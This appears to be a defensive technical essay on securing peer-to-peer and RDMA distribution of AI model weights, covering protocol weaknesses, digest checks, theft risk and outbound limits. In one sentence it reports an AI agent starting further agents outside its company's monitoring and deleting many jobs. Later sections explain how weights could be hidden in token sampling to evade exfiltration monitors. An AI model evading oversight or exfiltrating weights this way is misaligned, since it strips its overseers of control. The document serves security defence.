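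LMSYS describes SGLang's system for such updates in *Updating 1T parameters in seconds*. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) describes another. The developers measured all the times below themselves.

| System and model | Hosts in the test | Before | With direct transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelExpress, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | New host with 8 B200 GPUs | 8 minutes for the whole startup | 1 minute 44 seconds |
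| SGLang, Kimi-K2 (a trillion weights) | 32 training, 32 inference, 8 H100 GPUs each | 53.3 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Prime Intellect, GLM-5.2 | 8 training, 4 inference, 8 H200 GPUs each | 86.1 seconds | 3.9 seconds |

The transfer took less than 10 seconds of ModelExpress's startup time. It included the weights and a cache of compiled GPU programs, which a new host would otherwise spend minutes preparing.

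Runway, which makes video-generation models, built its system on NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication among GPUs. The sender's software takes part in an NCCL transfer, unlike in an RDMA read. One host sends to one other host at a time. Farias and Sammons (2026) report in *60x Faster Cold Starts* that the system reduced startup from minutes to seconds and saves 347 TB of transfers a day. Runway releases new software dozens of times a day, usually without changing the weights, so most of its downloads before this system were repeats.

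The speedups for reinforcement learning come from both RDMA and other changes. The older methods gathered the weights on one or a few GPUs and broadcast them from there, while the new ones let every training GPU send its own part. On a smaller model, Hao and colleagues' first RDMA version reduced the time from 64.72 to 25.02 seconds. Gathering less data on each training GPU then reduced it to 5.61 seconds, and overlapping the stages reduced it to 3.49.

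Prime Intellect's first version took 9.3 seconds. Letting the inference machines agree more often on when to pause cut this to 3.9 seconds. The company calculated a lower limit of one second, because each of the 32 inference GPUs needs about 50 GB of the 1,600 GB model and has a network card that carries 50 GB per second. In practice, each GPU received about 2.2 times the 50 GB it needed.

In SGLang's update, the trainer sends weights from ordinary memory rather than directly from its GPUs. It keeps a copy there in the layout the inference machines use, which takes 32 GB per training GPU. The extra copying slowed the update of one model with 30 billion weights from 2.5 seconds to 4.2 seconds.

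The reported figures also vary with who measured them. LMSYS says that connecting a pair of GPUs with NCCL takes hundreds of milliseconds. In tests with larger groups of GPUs, Zhu and colleagues, who were presenting a rival design, measured 10 to 110 seconds before NCCL sent any weights. Operators should therefore time these systems on their own machines.

### Who is on the other side

NVIDIA, LMSYS and Prime Intellect don't describe any authentication between the two hosts, encryption of the weights or check of the received tensors against a digest. Their accounts are mainly about speed, and an operator may have added protections that the accounts don't mention. But the accounts give no reason to assume that these protections are on by default.

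ModelExpress's identifier shows that two hosts have compatible layouts. It doesn't prove who they are, because any machine that knows the settings can compute it. vLLM's *RFork Guide* describes similar matching by configuration, structure and topology for another kind of processor. ModelExpress's set-up guide gives a server address that begins with "http", so an operator who copies it gets an unencrypted connection to the coordinator. According to the same guide, NVIDIA keeps storage credentials on each host and out of the ModelExpress server. That is a sensible precaution, but a host doesn't need those credentials if a peer sends it the weights.

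If a transfer fails partway, ModelExpress starts the model afresh, so it never serves half-written weights. Starting afresh doesn't protect against a transfer that completes with altered weights.

ModelExpress also copies compiled programs along with the weights, and these may be a greater risk because the new host will run them. NVIDIA says the host verifies the programs before installing them, but doesn't say what it checks them against. If it uses a reference value from the same peer that sent the programs, an intruder on that peer could run code on every new host that copies from it.

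When SGLang uses this method to start hosts, A sends its memory addresses and rkeys in response to an HTTP request, and LMSYS doesn't mention a login for that request. If A also accepts RDMA connections from any machine, anyone who can reach the HTTP port can copy the model.

The reinforcement-learning version sends weights in the other direction, with the trainer writing them into the memory of running inference hosts. An intruder with a key that permits writing could change a model while it is answering users. LMSYS says that these updates reuse the registration from the startup feature, so a host that asks for read access may also get write access. An operator can check this by requesting read access and trying to write to a test host with the key it receives.

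Prime Intellect's inference hosts read weights from the trainer, so they don't need permission to write to other machines, but the trainer has to expose the newest weights to them. ModelExpress publishes the addresses, and NIXL carries out the reads. A program using NIXL can choose any name, and the machine it reads from doesn't need to know that name in advance, so access depends on having the key.

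Runway has a handshake in which the receiver writes a random number to Redis, a shared database, and the sender adds one and writes it back. They then repeat this in the other direction. The handshake shows that both hosts are running and ready, which prevents NCCL from waiting forever for a dead host. But any machine that can write to that database could complete the handshake. Farias and Sammons don't mention encryption. They describe a check on the received weights, but it covers only a small sample.

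### How RDMA protects memory

An rkey works much like a password for a region of memory. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *NeVerMore*, describe the checks that a network card makes when a request arrives:

- The packet's checksums are correct.
- The packet belongs to an open connection and comes from the expected address.
- The packet has the expected sequence number.
- The rkey allows this connection to access the requested memory.

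The last check is that the connection belongs to the same protection domain as the memory. A's software assigns each to a domain when it registers the memory or opens the connection. This check separates two models only if A puts them in different domains, in which case a host connected for one can't read the other even with the right key.

Researchers have found weaknesses in nearly every part of this scheme. *A Double-Edged Sword* reported in 2019 that three generations of widely used network cards issued rkeys in a predictable sequence, so an attacker could guess them. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated unauthorised memory access and packets forged to appear to come from a legitimate host. The ten weaknesses that Taranov and Rothenberger listed with the code include predictable keys, a single domain for all connections, and the protocol's lack of encryption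 and authentication.

The 2022 work found that an ordinary user on a host could insert packets into any RDMA connection on the same network card, including the operating system's own. The attack worked even when IPsec encrypted the link, because the false packets entered before encryption. IPsec did stop attacks from other machines. In a fleet that distributes weights, the attack matters most on hosts where several programs or customers share a network card.

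Some of these findings may not apply to current hardware. The 2019 tests covered NVIDIA's ConnectX-3, -4 and -5 cards, while the ModelExpress test used ConnectX-7. A manufacturer can also make keys harder to guess, but that wouldn't help against eavesdroppers, because each read request carries its key across the network. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that RoCEv2, the common form of RDMA over Ethernet, exposes the headers and the data unless something else encrypts them.

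RDMA reads also leave little evidence. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists unauditable data accesses among the problems of switching to RDMA. A's software takes no part in the read, so it has no natural place to log it. A card that carries 50 GB per second can copy a 130 GB model in 2.6 seconds.

The key exchange is therefore the best place to control access, because A's software takes part in it and can require mutual TLS, check that B is allowed to have the model, and record the request. A's software also needs a way to revoke access. SGLang's transfer software keeps each registration until the weights leave memory or the program exits, so B's keys may remain valid for as long as A runs the model.

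Registering the memory again would replace the keys, but LMSYS found that this could take tens of seconds for a whole model. ModelExpress's single registration should make replacement much faster, but its one key then gives access to all the weights on that GPU. Similarly, in the design by Zhu and colleagues, a 64-byte handle gives one GPU access to all the weights on another GPU in the same group of machines.

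### Encryption in the network card

TLS normally runs on the main processor, which RDMA bypasses. Encrypting RDMA traffic without slowing it down therefore requires network hardware that does the encryption. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues proposed sRDMA, a protocol in which the network cards encrypt and authenticate each message. Google developed another protocol, PSP, and *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that many RDMA cards now include such encryption.

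NVIDIA (2025) lists IPsec, PSP and MACsec among the functions of its ConnectX-8 card. An operator with such cards can probably encrypt weight transfers with little loss of speed. IPsec and PSP protect internet-protocol packets, which RoCEv2 uses, while MACsec encrypts individual network links. InfiniBand, which LMSYS used in its tests, is a separate type of network built for RDMA. It has its own packet format, so IPsec and PSP don't cover its native traffic.

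An operator with older cards has fewer choices. Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, point out that cards with encryption are expensive and tie the buyer to one vendor. They moved the encryption into a programmable switch and reached 1.9 gigabits per second. At that speed, a 130 GB model would take about nine minutes to transfer. Besides being slow, their design encrypts equal blocks of data identically and doesn't detect tampering, so it is useful as a demonstration but not for distributing weights.

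Ultra Ethernet, a newer industry standard, includes optional encryption and authentication. Its secure domains are groups of machines, whereas a protection domain exists inside one card. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that the machines in a secure domain share a secret key, from which they can derive separate keys for each sender. An intruder on one machine could probably impersonate the others, as with a TLS certificate shared by all hosts, and probably read their traffic too. Giving each job its own secure domain, which the standard allows, reduces the number of machines at risk.

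Separating training from inference is harder when both use the same fast network. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model developer whose training GPUs send new weights directly to every inference GPU over such a network.

### Why the file's digest no longer matches

Encryption doesn't stop a compromised host from sending false weights. If the weights were sent as files, B would catch false ones by comparing digests, but it can't use the same digests for weights in GPU memory.

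Suppose a file contains two tensors, *x* and *y*, and its published digest is *H*(*x* ‖ *y*). While loading the file, A alternates the rows of *x* and *y* and stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. A's memory now holds different bytes from the file, so their digest won't match the published one, even though A loaded the file correctly. B can't recover the original bytes to check them, because quantization discards information.

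The amount of data can also change when weights are loaded onto GPUs. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took up 805 GB on disk and 868 GB across four GPUs. Each GPU needed its own copy of some weights, and the GPUs used a different format from the files.

Runway had this problem in production. Its software computed hashes just after the download, before converting some models to an 8-bit format. Receivers then compared the converted weights with hashes of the originals, found a mismatch and restarted. Runway now computes the hashes when the model is ready to serve.

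To save time, Runway hashes only 100 weights from each tensor. If a fraction *q* of the weights in one tensor are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰.

The check has a 63% chance of detecting damage to a tensor if 1% of its weights are wrong, and about a 10% chance if 0.1% are wrong. It would almost certainly detect damage spread over a thousand tensors. It would miss a single wrong weight in a tensor of ten million 99,999 times out of 100,000, although Farias and Sammons give a flipped bit as an example of what it is meant to catch.

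The check offers little protection against a deliberate attack. The sample positions come from a fixed seed, so an intruder who has read the code knows which weights are checked and can alter the others. The reference hashes are in the same Redis database that hosts use to find each other, and anyone who can write to it could replace them.

### Digests for weights in memory

An operator could create new reference digests after the conversion. One trusted host would load the signed files, check them, convert the weights and compute a digest of what each GPU holds. The operator would sign these digests, and every later host would check its own GPU memory against them. The fleet would need a separate set of digests for each combination of model version, layout and number format, and possibly for each software version and type of GPU.

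This works only if the conversion always produces the same bytes. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce quantized files and found that small differences in settings or processors can change the output. Inside one fleet the operator controls both, so the bytes are more likely to match. Loading the model separately on two hosts and comparing the results would show whether they do.

Converting the model before distribution makes the copies easier to verify. Zhu and colleagues divide and quantize the weights once, offline, and store them as one continuous image for each GPU, which hosts then copy unchanged. Zhu and colleagues did this for speed and don't propose a digest, but a fixed image can have a signed list of chunk digests like any other file. For a 217 GB image in 64 MiB chunks, the list would have 3,234 entries and take up about 103 kB.

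Computing the digests would take longer than the transfer. Zhu and colleagues copied the model to new hosts in about 0.32 seconds. Hashing 868 GB with SHA-256 on 100 processor cores, at 2 GB per second each, takes 4.3 seconds, plus the time to move the data out of GPU memory. The GPUs could probably do this faster than the processor cores by using a hash tree. Even several extra seconds would add little to a startup that otherwise takes more than a minute, as in the ModelExpress test.

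Reinforcement learning produces new weights at every step, so their digests can't be computed in advance. However, both Prime Intellect and Hao and colleagues send the weights before the final conversion, and each receiver knows from the start which parts it will need. The trainer could therefore sign a digest of each part along with the step number, to prevent rollback to older weights, and the receiver could check it before converting the data.

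In Prime Intellect's test, each inference host received about 880 GB per update. Hashing that on 100 cores would take 4.4 seconds, longer than the update itself took, so many developers will probably skip the check during training. When training ends, they can still save the finished model as a file, sign it, and have the hosts that serve users start from it.

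## What one compromised host exposes, and how to limit it

An intruder with full control of an inference host can copy the weights of the model it runs, however they arrived. Better hardware may eventually prevent this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for processors that receive weights encrypted, decrypt them internally and keep the decrypted weights inaccessible to the host's software. It reports that current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, still depends on the host's main processor for part of this isolation. Until that changes, an operator should assume that the weights on a compromised host have been stolen, and work out what else the intruder can reach from there.

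### What sharing adds

Suppose a fleet of 2,600 hosts, the size of Uber's test, serves 20 models on 130 hosts each. An intruder on one host gets one model if hosts download only from an origin that checks permissions, but all 20 if every peer may request every file.

Sharing also gives the intruder more to attack. A host that only downloads doesn't need Dragonfly's request port or its two chunk ports, so a fleet of 2,600 such hosts could close 7,800 ports.

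Finally, sharing makes a theft harder to notice. If 200 hosts each load a 130 GB model three times a day, they move 78 TB a day, and one stolen copy adds 0.17%. In a fleet without sharing, a 130 GB transfer between two inference hosts would be much easier to notice. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, recommends watching for unusual communication inside the data centre, but warns that the size and speed of these installations make it very hard to detect anomalies in real time.

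### The chance that one host falls

Suppose that each of the 2,600 hosts has a 0.001 chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The figure is only illustrative. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93, or 93%.

For one particular model on 130 hosts, the same formula gives a 12% risk if only the hosts that run the model can get it. If any host can request it from a peer, the risk rises to 93%.

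Independence is unrealistic because the hosts run the same software, trust the same certificate authority and have the same administrators. A single flaw or stolen password can give an intruder access to many of them, and an intruder on one host will try to reach others. In the extreme case, where either every host is compromised or none is, the chance of any break-in is 0.1%, but a break-in compromises the whole fleet. The average number of compromised hosts is 2.6 both in this case and when hosts are independent. A real fleet lies somewhere between the two, so the independence assumption behind the 93% figure probably overstates how often break-ins happen and understates how far they spread.

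The intruder can copy 130 GB in about 7 minutes at 0.3 GB per second, or in about 10 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Dragonfly's default upload limit doesn't slow the copying, because it is 50 GB per second for each host, four times what that link can carry. The client also accepts at most 400 requests per second on its request port, from all requesters combined. Its reference configuration lists no such limit for the chunk ports, but one would hardly matter there, since 400 chunks of 64 MiB per second come to 27 GB per second, more than the link can carry.

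### Controls and what they cost

The table shows how much each measure slows the distribution of a 130 GB model across 200 hosts with links of 25 GB per second (200 gigabits per second). Unrestricted sharing takes a little over 5 seconds in the ideal case. The first two rows assume that the network enforces the restriction.

| Control | Eavesdropper | Intruder on one host | Intruder on the coordinator | Insider | Cost in speed |
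|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only dedicated seeders serve | Not stopped | Can't serve false chunks, can still request files | Can't send hosts to a hostile peer | Can't run a serving peer, can still request files | 104 seconds with ten seeders |
| Sharing within one rack | Not stopped | Reaches only that rack's peers | Can redirect hosts only within a rack | Reaches only that rack's peers | About 130 seconds from one origin |
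| Network rules between peers | Not stopped | Reaches only permitted hosts | Can't bring in outside machines | Stopped on machines outside the group | Almost none |
| Limits per requester | Not stopped | Slowed | Not stopped | Slowed | 7 minutes at 0.3 GB per second |
| Prompt deletion | Not stopped | Finds no old models on the host | Has fewer copies to find | Finds no old models on the host | A new download when a model returns |
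| Download logs | Not recorded | Detected, often too late | Detected if the logs are elsewhere | Detected, often too late | Almost none |
| Outbound limits | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed, unless they carry out a drive | None for loading within the site |

None of the controls inside the fleet stops an eavesdropper, so the operator still has to encrypt the chunks.

**Dedicated seeders.** If *k* seeders with links of speed *u* supply *N* hosts with a file of size *F*, the transfer takes

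*N* × *F* / (*k* × *u*).

Ten seeders need 104 seconds at 25 GB per second, but almost two and a half hours at 0.3 GB per second. If the seeders serve all the chunks, ordinary hosts can close their chunk ports. But the seeders hold every model, so each one has to check who may fetch which file.

**Sharing within a rack or region.** With eight hosts to a rack, the 200 hosts fill 25 racks. If hosts share only within their rack, the origin must send a first copy to each rack, for a total of 3.25 TB instead of 130 GB. The number of pairs of hosts that may connect falls from 19,900 to 700. How much this protects depends on where the operator places the models. If all eight hosts in a rack run the same model, an intruder on one gains nothing from the other seven. If the operator places 20 models at random, a rack may hold up to eight of them. Confining sharing to a region slows distribution far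 less, because only one copy per region travels a long distance, but an intruder can still search the whole region.

Dragonfly lets an operator label each host with a data centre and a location, but neither these labels nor its scheduler groups confine sharing, so the operator has to restrict it at the network level.

**Network rules.** A firewall on host B can refuse connections to the chunk port from any host outside B's group. An intruder on host A can switch off A's firewall but not B's. These rules barely affect speed. The main effort is keeping them up to date as hosts change jobs, because a late update blocks legitimate downloads and a forgotten one leaves access open that should have been removed.

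Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. Rules for traffic between zones suit a fleet that loads its models from the storage zone. With peer-to-peer distribution, nearly all the traffic can stay within the computing zone, so the operator needs rules inside that zone as well.

A rate limit per requester is easy to get around if each peer applies it separately. If every peer sends one requester at most 20 MB per second, a thief who asks all 199 peers at once receives about 4 GB per second and finishes in 33 seconds. A limit on the thief's own network link works better, if a switch enforces it rather than software on the host. At 0.3 GB per second the theft takes 7 minutes, but every legitimate download takes just as long.

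A daily quota interferes less with uncompromised hosts. A host that loads one 130 GB model twice a day needs a quota of 260 GB. At that quota, an intruder who wants all 20 models, or 2.6 TB, needs ten days even at full network speed. But the quota can block a host that the operator switches between models several times in one day, so the system that assigns jobs should be able to raise it.

If a model runs on 200 hosts but old copies remain on 1,000, the chance that an intruder lands on a host with a copy is 63% by the formula above. Deleting each copy as soon as its host changes jobs reduces this to 18%, but deletion alone helps little if the intruder can request the model from a host that still runs it.

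**Logs.** Logging every chunk that 200 hosts download produces 387,600 entries, or about 39 MB at 100 bytes each. The serving host has to write the log, because an intruder can stop the client on a compromised machine from logging. It should also send each entry off the host immediately. Dragonfly's tracing feature could supply some of this data, but the reference configuration leaves it commented out. Switches can also record how many bytes each pair of addresses exchanged, and an intruder on a host can't edit those records.

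The most useful alert checks downloads against the list of assigned jobs and flags any host that fetches a model it isn't due to run. On a 100-gigabit link, the copy will finish before anyone reads the alert. The operator can still identify from the log which models the intruder has, and may have time to stop the weights from being sent out of the data center.

Gaps in logging matter more for theft than for sabotage, because copying a file breaks nothing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a report by the developer of the Claude models, describes how an AI agent on a sensitive cluster started further agents outside the company's monitoring. Staff found out because one of those agents deleted many jobs. If it had copied a file instead, they might not have noticed.

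### Limits on traffic leaving the data centre

An intruder who has gathered the weights on one machine usually still has to send them out. An inference fleet sends its users mostly text, which is small compared with a model. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The limits are meant to make theft slow enough for the company's security staff to detect and block it, even if the intruder has otherwise taken over much of the system. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit, so that it holds even when nobody detects the attempt.

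How low the limit can go depends on what the fleet has to send. Suppose that 200 hosts each produce 5,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes per token. The fleet then needs 4 MB per second for its replies, and an intruder who used all of that capacity could send out

130 GB / 4 MB per second = 32,500 seconds, or about 9 hours

for the 130 GB model. The 805 GB model would take a little over two days. A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights, and one who needed only a tenth of the bytes would get the smaller model out in under an hour. Outbound limits therefore protect a large model with few users much better than a small one with many. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes a model much larger than the output that must cross the boundary. They suggest reducing that output, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its replies before they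 leave.

The limit has to cover the whole site. If it applied to each host separately, an intruder with access to all 200 could send 650 MB from each, which might not look unusual on any of them.

An intruder can also hide weights inside ordinary-looking replies. A language model picks each token partly at random, and whoever controls the choice can encode data in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes having a separate server repeat the calculation with the same random seed and check whether the model would have picked those tokens. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this cut the amount of data an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

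Later work found a limit to this method. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that operators can check after every reply without accumulating false alarms. Across four models, it quickly caught every attacker who didn't know the random seed. Some attackers who knew the seed, as an intruder on the inference host presumably would, escaped detection for 250 replies by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, sending the 130 GB model would take about 35 trillion tokens, or 400 days of the example fleet's entire output, but sending a 32-byte decryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens. An operator who encrypts model files should therefore keep the encrypted copies inside the boundary too.

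Peer-to-peer distribution conflicts with outbound limits when peers share across sites, because exempting chunks from the limit gives a thief a fast way to copy the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues rule out this exemption. They keep each group of machines with access to the weights in a single facility, forbid direct network links between such groups, and require encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the outbound limit. This is tolerable for a finished model, since a courier can bring one drive to each site and the hosts there can share its contents.

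Limits on transfers inside the site are harder to reconcile with peer-to-peer distribution. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends these limits as well, with the model servers physically separate from the machines that send out replies. A limit between those two groups would not affect distribution, but a limit between the model servers would block the transfers that peers rely on. An operator could open the chunk ports only during a planned rollout, but a replacement host that starts at another time would have to load from a central store.

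### What published guidance asks for

RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which appears to still be the current edition, sets out five security levels. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require free read access to all the weights, so organisations can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. A chunk port, by contrast, exists only to hand out copies. In its online guide, RAND also advises organisations to isolate the storage that holds weights from outside access.

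RAND's 2026 publications extend this work without replacing it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to research know-how, which a person can pass on in a short conversation. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more relevant to a server fleet. It proposes purpose-built sites at Security Level 5, the highest level, with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. A diode could let weights into a site but not out, although replies to users would still need an exit. Peers couldn't share weights across a diode, because a peer has to send a request before it receives a chunk. RAND thinks these sites could be built with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response because they have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access.

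The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 of March 2026, also aims at Level 5. It assumes attackers with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts, which few operators need to plan for. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a more modest goal. Its controls include limits on outbound traffic, network segmentation, central monitoring and a second employee's approval for access to weights. It excludes state attackers with novel methods and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. An operator with the same exclusions cannot be sure of protection against the insider in the table, even with every control in place.

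### Central caches instead

A central cache is a dedicated server that fetches a model from the origin and sends it to many hosts, which never send it to each other. It does the same work as a dedicated seeder. With links of 25 GB per second each, 46 caches could deliver a 130 GB model to 2,600 hosts in just under five minutes. A host that waits that long once a day loses about 0.35% of its time.

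In return, the operator has 46 machines to harden and watch instead of 2,600. Every download passes through a machine that can check permission and write a log, and an intruder on an ordinary host finds no chunk ports to attack. At the same 0.001 risk per machine, the chance that at least one cache is compromised is 4.5%, compared with 93% for at least one machine in the fleet. The caches hold every model, so attackers will try harder to get into them, and the real risk depends on how well the operator protects them. The operator could build them on object storage, which Guo and Tomlinson call the backbone of AI data centres. They describe it as serving many readers in parallel at relatively low cost and supporting only two basic operations, storing an object and fetching one. That leaves less room for the kind of flaw that let Dragonfly's peers write to each other's disks.

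Peer-to-peer distribution has the advantage when links are slow, models are very large or demand is sudden. With links of 0.3 GB per second, the same 46 caches would need almost seven hours, while peers could finish in a little over seven minutes. Even on fast links, the caches would take half an hour to distribute an 805 GB model, and peers about half a minute in the ideal case. That half hour may matter a great deal to an operator who has to replace a dangerous model everywhere at once. Peers can also fetch chunks from within their own rack. Caches send every copy across links that many racks share, so the five-minute estimate holds only if those links can carry the load. Hosts that already hold a model can also keep supplying it when the central machines fail.

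Nobody seems to have published a measured comparison of the two on the same fleet, so these times are calculations under ideal conditions. They suggest that caches are better for private weights wherever the network can deliver them in a few minutes. Public weights aren't secret, so hosts that check strong digests from a trusted source lose little security by sharing them.

An operator who already runs Dragonfly can get most of the benefit of caches by adding seed peers and turning off sharing on every other host. The sharing setting applies to the whole client, so a host that should share public software but not private weights would need two clients. The operator should also block the chunk ports at the network level, in case the client leaves them open when sharing is off.
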